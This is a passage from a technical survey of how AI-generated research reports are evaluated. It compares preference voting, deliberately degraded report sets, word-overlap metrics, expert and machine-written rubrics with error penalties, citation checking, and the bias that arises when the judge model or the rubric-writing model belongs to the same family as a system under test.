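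This question never comes up in a choice set. An editor could make a worse version of A by deleting the section on lending or adding a second false claim. The student and the investor would both prefer the original A to that version, even though the original contains the error about subsidies. They would also prefer B to a damaged copy of B. A judge could therefore get every such comparison right whatever value it gave to $c$, so its score would not predict its choice between A and B.

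Sun and colleagues provide some evidence of how people make this choice. Voters cited "more complete" in 61% of the votes they explained and "more accurate" in 49%. In 37 of 500 sampled pairs, three AI judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. Voters picked the more correct report in 15 of those 37 pairs (41%), while the judges did so in 68% to 78%. This is not enough to conclude that people prefer attractive charts to correct results, because the 95% interval for the voters runs from 26% to 57% and the same AI judges decided which reports were more correct. Still, voters may well miss errors that take a statistician to find.

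When a judge is tested on agreement with votes, checking facts helps it little if the voters don't notice errors. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluator that scores reports separately, compares them, and looks up important claims in outside sources. It matched one human reviewer's preferences on 69 of 80 pairs, and it still matched 69 when the scoring left out the results of the source checks. It agreed with the reviewer least often on the quality of evidence, at 59%. With only one reviewer, the study can't show whether the evaluator or the reviewer was wrong when they disagreed.

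Preference judging therefore compares reports that really differ, but without the certain labels that deliberate degradation provides. An evaluator that does well at one task may not do well at the other. Wu and colleagues also tested their evaluator on rewritten reports that people had confirmed were better, worse or equally good. It recognized 32 of 40 improvements and 26 of 39 equivalent versions, but only 19 of 40 degradations. They ran this test with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash instead of GPT-5.5, which may account for part of the gap. They also used the same rewrites to choose the cut-off for a tie, so the results are probably better than they would be on new rewrites.

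## Comparison with scoring against references and rubrics

Picking the original from degraded versions and voting between rival reports both require at least two reports on the same question. Someone with a single report can instead compare it with a text already accepted as good, or check it against a list of criteria. Both methods give the report a score, and scoring degraded versions can show whether the score falls when a report gets worse.

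### Word overlap

The simplest reference-based metrics compare words. BLEU, from 2002, measures how many of a text's sequences of one to four words also occur in the reference, and penalizes texts that are shorter than the reference. ROUGE-L, from 2004, finds the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, whether or not the words are next to each other. If that series has $L$ words and the two texts have $m$ and $n$, a common form of the score is

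$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2L}{m+n}.$$

Suppose that an accepted report on the invented city of Marlow ends with these two sentences:

> Remote work caused most of the rise. Investors should avoid buildings whose main tenant has a lease ending before 2029.

One new report gives the same explanation and advice in other words:

> Offices emptied mainly because staff began working from home. Buyers should steer clear of any block whose biggest occupier can leave before 2029.

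Another copies the reference but changes one word, which steers investors away from the wrong buildings:

> Remote work caused most of the rise. Investors should avoid buildings whose main tenant has a lease ending after 2029.

The accurate paraphrase has only four words in the same order as the reference, so its ROUGE-L score is 8/43, or 0.19. Its BLEU score is 0 because it shares no three consecutive words with the reference. The false copy scores 0.95 on ROUGE-L and 0.90 on BLEU.

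BERTScore, from 2019, compares words by meaning. A language model turns each word into a list of numbers that reflects its context, and the metric matches each word with the closest one in the other text. "Tenant" can then match "occupier", which raises the paraphrase's score. But the false copy scores very high too, because 19 of its 20 words are the same and "before" and "after" occur in similar contexts.

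### Scores that rise after damage

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, tested how such metrics respond to altered texts. They used seven datasets of peer reviews, summaries and answers to questions. Some alterations, which they call degradations, remove or corrupt information, and should lower the score. Others, called manipulations, change the style or add filler without adding information, and should not raise it. They measured the effect as

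$$d = \frac{\mu_{\text{altered}} - \mu_{\text{original}}}{\sqrt{(\sigma_{\text{altered}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{original}}^2)/2}},$$

where $\mu$ is the average score and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. The table gives $d$ for one set of peer-grading reviews.

| Change to the review | ROUGE-L | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict reversed | +0.28 | +0.63 |
| Every other sentence deleted | −0.04 | −0.19 |
| Cut to about a tenth of its length | −2.43 | −2.18 |
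| Rephrased with the same meaning | +0.47 | +0.68 |
| Meaningless filler added | +0.48 | +0.41 |

Reversing a review's verdict raised both scores, probably because of the rewriting itself, since a harmless rephrasing raised them even more. On another set of peer reviews, rephrasing lowered ROUGE-L by 1.97, so whether the score rises or falls depends on whether the editor's wording happens to resemble the references. Both metrics also correlated negatively with human ratings on the reviews in the table.

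AI judges that compared each text with a reference agreed with people much better. Three of the four judges tested marked down the reversed verdicts on all three sets of peer reviews, but GPT-4o-mini did so on only one. Manipulations raised the judges' scores in 18 to 26 of 30 tests. The judges also failed to mark down 4 to 10 of 37 degradations, though some of these may not have been mistakes. In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a new text from limited information, such as a news story's opening or, for medical questions, just the question. The researchers counted this as a degradation, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the new medical answers much higher than the originals ($d = +1.18$), and Haiku's answers may have been better. A builder of report sets would face the same problem if an editor accidentally improved a report.

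Xu and colleagues propose a metric that resists manipulation better. It splits the reference into single statements, and an AI judge decides which of them the new text supports. The judge then does the same with references from unrelated tasks, and the score is the difference:

$$\text{score} = \text{share supported, own reference} - \text{share supported, unrelated references}.$$

A text that supports 70% of its own reference's statements and 10% of the unrelated statements scores 0.6. Vague filler adds little to the score because it tends to fit every reference equally. The metric failed only 3 of the 37 degradation tests and none of the manipulation tests, but it agreed with human ratings less than the AI judges did.

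A metric can also pass the manipulation tests by being insensitive. An earlier metric, which uses whole texts instead of statements, passed all 30 but missed 15 of the 37 degradations. The degradation tests are also fairly lenient, since they require only a statistically significant fall in the average score. Suppose scores on 200 texts fall by an average of 0.2 times the standard deviation of the changes. The test statistic is $-0.2\sqrt{200} \approx -2.8$, so the metric passes. But if the changes are normally distributed, it scores the degraded version lower only 58% of the time.

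### Scoring against another report

Du and colleagues score research reports using both a reference report and criteria written for each question. Their AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, first sets weights for four dimensions (comprehensiveness, insight, instruction-following and readability) several times and averages them. It then writes weighted criteria within each dimension, reads the new report alongside the reference, and scores both on every criterion.

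Here is an example with invented weights and marks:

| Dimension | Weight | New report | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.30 | 8 | 9 |
| Insight | 0.35 | 6 | 8 |
| Instruction-following | 0.20 | 9 | 9 |
| Readability | 0.15 | 8 | 8 |
| Weighted total | | 7.5 | 8.5 |

The new report's final score is therefore 7.5/(7.5 + 8.5), or 46.9 on the benchmark's scale of 0 to 100. A small error hardly affects this number. If the report loses two marks for an invented vacancy rate on a criterion worth 0.20 of comprehensiveness, the total falls by $2 \times 0.20 \times 0.30 = 0.12$, and the final score falls from 46.9 to 46.5.

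Without the reference, the method's agreement with experts fell from 71.3% of pairs to 66.6%, and a simple request for a score reached only 58.9%. Using the same criteria for every question gave 68.3%. With 300 pairs of reports, each figure has a standard error of nearly three points, so the smaller differences could be luck. Du and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.995 between the method's and the experts' average scores for systems, but there were only four systems, and even the simple request reached 0.989.

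The choice of reference is a weakness, because all the references came from Google's Gemini research agent and the judge was also a Gemini model. In the 2025 results, Google's agent scored highest at 48.9, followed by OpenAI's at 47.0, Perplexity's at 42.3 and Grok's at 40.2. An agent compared with its own earlier reports would be expected to score near 50. This doesn't prove that the ranking is wrong. If the judge's marks for two reports on the same question stay the same, changing the reference can't change their order, because the ratio always rises with a report's own total. But the judge reads the reference alongside each report, so a reference with a different structure or emphasis could change the marks.

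### Who writes the criteria

A judge can use a rubric without a reference report, but the scores then depend on the rubric's criteria. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses the same 101 items for all of its 50 questions. The items come from 80 published standards for research and professional reports in 20 fields, and an AI judge scores each item from 1 to 10. Using the same items makes scores comparable across questions, but items that fit every topic can't specify the facts a particular report needs, such as the right selenium compound or the date when leases end. For each question, an expert therefore writes guidance that lists what a good report should contain, and another expert reviews it.

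Han and colleagues tested the parts of this method on 45 reports, each rated by two experts. The table gives averages for five AI judges. The last column gives Krippendorff's alpha, which measures how well the judges agreed with each other and is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| What the judge had | Correlation with experts | Agreement on pairs | Agreement among judges |
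|---|---|---|---|
| A request for overall quality | 0.64 | 66% | 0.46 |
| General dimensions | 0.67 | 80% | 0.32 |
| 101 detailed items | 0.62 | 78% | 0.33 |
| 101 items and expert guidance | 0.75 | 84% | 0.55 |

The experts' own ratings correlated at 0.81, and they agreed on 79% of pairs. The detailed items alone were no better than general dimensions. The gain came with the guidance, which gave the judges knowledge of the subject. The experiment didn't test the guidance without the 101 items, so it can't show whether the items were needed.

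*DRACO* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts the expert knowledge into the criteria. Its benchmark has 100 questions based on requests to Perplexity's research agent. Each question has its own rubric with an average of 39 criteria, about half of which concern specific facts. Twenty-six experts wrote the rubrics with help from a language model. An AI judge decides only whether the report meets each criterion.

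Criteria can also come from a program. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) starts from a Wikipedia article and follows its links for up to three steps. Claude Opus 4.8 chooses which links to keep and groups them into topics, each with ten main directions and the facts that branch off from them. It then writes a research question about each topic and one criterion for every link, such as whether the report explains how two people or events are connected. This produced 144 questions and 44,102 criteria, or about 306 per question, far more than experts could write by hand. The research agents see only the question.

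With so many criteria, the structure of a report's coverage becomes visible. Breadth, $B$, measures how well a report covers the main directions, and depth, $D$, how far it follows chains of related facts. The overall score for a question is

$$S = \sqrt{BD},$$

so a report that is strong on one can't fully make up for weakness on the other. But these criteria measure only coverage. A report loses nothing for adding false statements, and it may lose points for leaving out facts that the user didn't need.

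### Penalties for errors

*DRACO* handles errors with negative weights. If $w_i$ is the weight of a criterion, the score is

$$\text{score} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\text{sum of } w_i \text{ for all criteria met}}{\text{sum of all positive } w_i}\right) \times 100\%.$$

Meeting a negative criterion means making the mistake it describes. Outside medicine, the usual penalty is between 10 and 25 points. In medicine, the penalty can be 50 points for harmful clinical guidance and 500 for a dangerous recommendation, while no positive criterion is worth more than 20.

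A rubric's penalty fixes in advance how much an error counts, whereas voters comparing two reports may weigh the same error differently. The thorough report on Marlow wrongly states that the city will subsidize converting offices into flats, while the thin report contains no errors. If the thorough report earns 80 of the 100 points available for positive criteria and the thin one earns 40, a 25-point penalty for the false claim leaves the thorough report ahead by 55 to 40. A 50-point penalty puts the thin report ahead by 40 to 30. The rubric doesn't show which penalty is right, but it makes the choice explicit so that other people can challenge it.

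The larger problem is that experts have to foresee the error. Only 415 of the 3,934 criteria in *DRACO* are negative, and negative criteria about factual accuracy average 0.4 per question. If no criterion mentions subsidies, the false claim about them doesn't lower the score. A mistake can also lower the score by making the report fail a positive criterion, as when a report recommends selenite and the criterion requires selenate. Any claim that no criterion covers can be wrong without affecting the score for factual accuracy.

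### Separate methods for separate qualities

Wang and colleagues found that a single rating from 0 to 10 agreed poorly with human judgments, so they use a different procedure for each quality. For the main assessments, they average the results of two judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.

| Quality | What the judge does | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation | Answers ten yes-or-no questions, the same for every report | 98.3% |
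| Coverage | Answers yes-or-no questions written for the topic | 100% |
| Consistency | Looks for contradictions, each of which lowers the score | 82% |
| Missing citations | Looks for factual claims without a source, each of which lowers the score | 85.9% |
| Depth of analysis | Compares the report with a baseline report, in both orders | 92.5% |

Agreement is highest where the judge answers narrow questions and lowest where it has to find contradictions anywhere in the text. But the coverage figure seems to mean that people always favored at least one of the two judges' assessments, which is easier to achieve than matching scores people gave without seeing the judges' answers.

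The yes-or-no format helped in *DRBench Pro* too. Three AI judges first rated 3,695 criteria as "satisfied", "partially satisfied" or "not satisfied", and the researchers compared their verdicts with labels reviewed by people. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which averages a judge's accuracy over the possible verdicts and is 1 for a perfect match. The best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.806, which rose to 0.893 when "partially satisfied" counted as "not satisfied". Huang and colleagues note the same trend in ResearchRubrics, a benchmark with expert-written criteria.

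### Checking claims against sources

Several of these projects also open the sources that a report cites. Wang and colleagues' benchmark, LiveResearchBench, sorts citation errors into dead links, irrelevant pages and pages that don't support the claim. In reports on markets, three of the best systems of 2025 each averaged between 65 and 92 citation errors. Most were unsupported claims, and a claim with several unsuitable sources counted several times.

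Many statements have no citation of their own but depend on an earlier one that does. A report might cite a source for Marlow's vacancy rate of 19% in 2024 and then add that the rate had risen by eight points since 2019. Han and colleagues have a language model find the earlier sentences on which each sentence depends. The sources to check for sentence $s_i$ are then

$$V(s_i) = C(s_i) \cup \bigcup_{k \in R(s_i)} C(s_k),$$

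where $C$ is the set of sources that a sentence cites and $R(s_i)$ is the set of earlier sentences it relies on. In their tests, the program found about 90% of the claims in a report, and its best setting reached an F1 score of about 92% when deciding whether sources supported them.

These checks can change how a system is judged. In *DEER*, GPT-5 without web access scored 6.2 out of 10 for the soundness of its analysis, and OpenAI's research agent scored 5.3. But GPT-5 scored only 2.1 for the integrity of its information, compared with 7.1 for the agent. A judge that looked only at the argument would have preferred GPT-5 despite its much weaker evidence.

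Building a degraded set doesn't involve checking the report's claims against their sources. Someone who plants a false statement knows where it is, but doesn't learn whether the rest of the report is true. Source checking covers the whole report, but there is no list of known errors to compare its results with. A checker that finds 65 errors may have missed another 20, and a claim can match its source even though the source is wrong. Swapped citations like those in REFLECT could be used to measure how many errors a checker misses, provided that whoever swaps them first confirms that each source supports only its own claim.

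### How far the scores depend on the tools

Claude Opus 5 ranked first among the 16 systems in *DRBench Pro* with 57.0%, followed by Grok 4.5 with 51.0%, OpenAI's o3 Deep Research with 49.5%, and Qwen3.8 Max, using the researchers' own search software, with 47.9%. The ranking barely changed when the researchers varied the settings of their formulas. The scores also ranked reports much as experts did, with average Kendall correlations of 0.70 to 0.75 on 72 reports. If there are no ties, about 85% to 88% of report pairs were in the same order in both rankings.

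But a Claude model had built the questions and criteria. When Huang and colleagues had Kimi K2.6 rebuild ten of the cases, Claude Opus 5's lead over Grok 4.5 shrank from 5.6 points to 2.6. Ten cases are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result suggests that a rubric may favor models from the same family as the model that wrote it.

Scores also depend on which model is the judge. In *DRACO*, the top system, Perplexity's agent running on Claude Opus 4.6, scored 70.5% with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge, 50.4% with GPT-5.2 and 75.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Zhong and colleagues describe the ranking as stable, and the top four systems did keep their order. Lower down, however, OpenAI's o3 agent beat Claude Opus 4.5 by 5.4 points with Gemini as the judge and lost to it by 9.3 with Sonnet. Repeated gradings by the same judge differed by less than a point, so a judge's consistency with itself is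 weak evidence that another judge would agree.

Perplexity created this benchmark, and its own agent came first. The company made the test harder for its agent in one respect, by sending back any question on which the agent scored above 90%. It chose Gemini as the main judge after an internal comparison with human judgements, but did not publish a figure for how closely they agreed.

### Expert time and new reports

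The first draft of each rubric in *DRACO* took an expert 45 to 60 minutes, or 75 to 100 hours for 100 questions. A second expert then reviewed the draft, and about 45% went back for revision because Perplexity's agent had scored too well. LiveResearchBench took more than 1,500 hours of human work. Grading costs little by comparison, at about 13 cents per question for DeepResearch Bench and 50 cents to a dollar per report for DEER, including the source checks.

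Degraded sets also take human time, mainly for checking the edits. The larger difference is that a finished rubric can grade any number of new reports on its question, while a finished degraded set can only test how well a judge picks out the original.

A rubric score combines dozens of judgements, so one small error changes it slightly or not at all. Comparing the original with a copy that differs in a single sentence isolates the error and tests whether the scorer gives the flawed copy a lower score.

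### Testing a rubric with degraded reports

Planted flaws can show whether a rubric scorer notices damage, and REFLECT's results already suggest that rubrics help judges do so on reports. With a rubric like those in *DRACO*, the test can be more precise, because the builder can predict the change in the score. Suppose that the original meets criterion $i$, which has a positive weight, and that an edit makes the report fail only that criterion. If neither version scores below zero, the score should fall by

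$$\Delta S = \frac{w_i}{\text{sum of all positive weights}}.$$

If the positive criteria for the Marlow question are worth 100 points and the warning about leases is worth 10, deleting the warning should lower the report's score by 10 percentage points.

The tester should compare the verdicts on single criteria as well as the totals. Suppose that a rubric has 39 criteria and that the judge changes its verdict on each of the 38 unaffected ones 2% of the time, merely because it is reading a slightly different text. The probability that at least one of them changes is

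$$1 - 0.98^{38} \approx 0.54.$$

So in about half of the pairs, an accidental change could hide or exaggerate the effect of the flaw. Harmless rewrites of the original would show how often such changes happen.

If the score doesn't fall, the verdicts show why. The judge may have overlooked a flaw that the rubric covers, in which case a better judge or a clearer criterion may help. Or the rubric may have no criterion that covers the flaw, in which case even a perfect judge would give both versions the same score. To find such gaps, the person planting the flaws should work without seeing the rubric. APTBench's edits for missing key points wouldn't suit a test of DeepResearch Bench's scorer, because the editor probably worked from the same criteria that the scorer uses.

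The scoring formula can hide damage too. *DRACO* raises every negative score to zero, so a medical report that totals −50 points ties with a degraded version that totals −400. The tester can avoid this by comparing the unadjusted totals.

Reference-based scorers must also use a report other than the original as the reference. If the original served as its own reference, it would score 1 on ROUGE-L and any edited copy would score less, even if the edit were harmless. The metric would then select the original every time without measuring quality.
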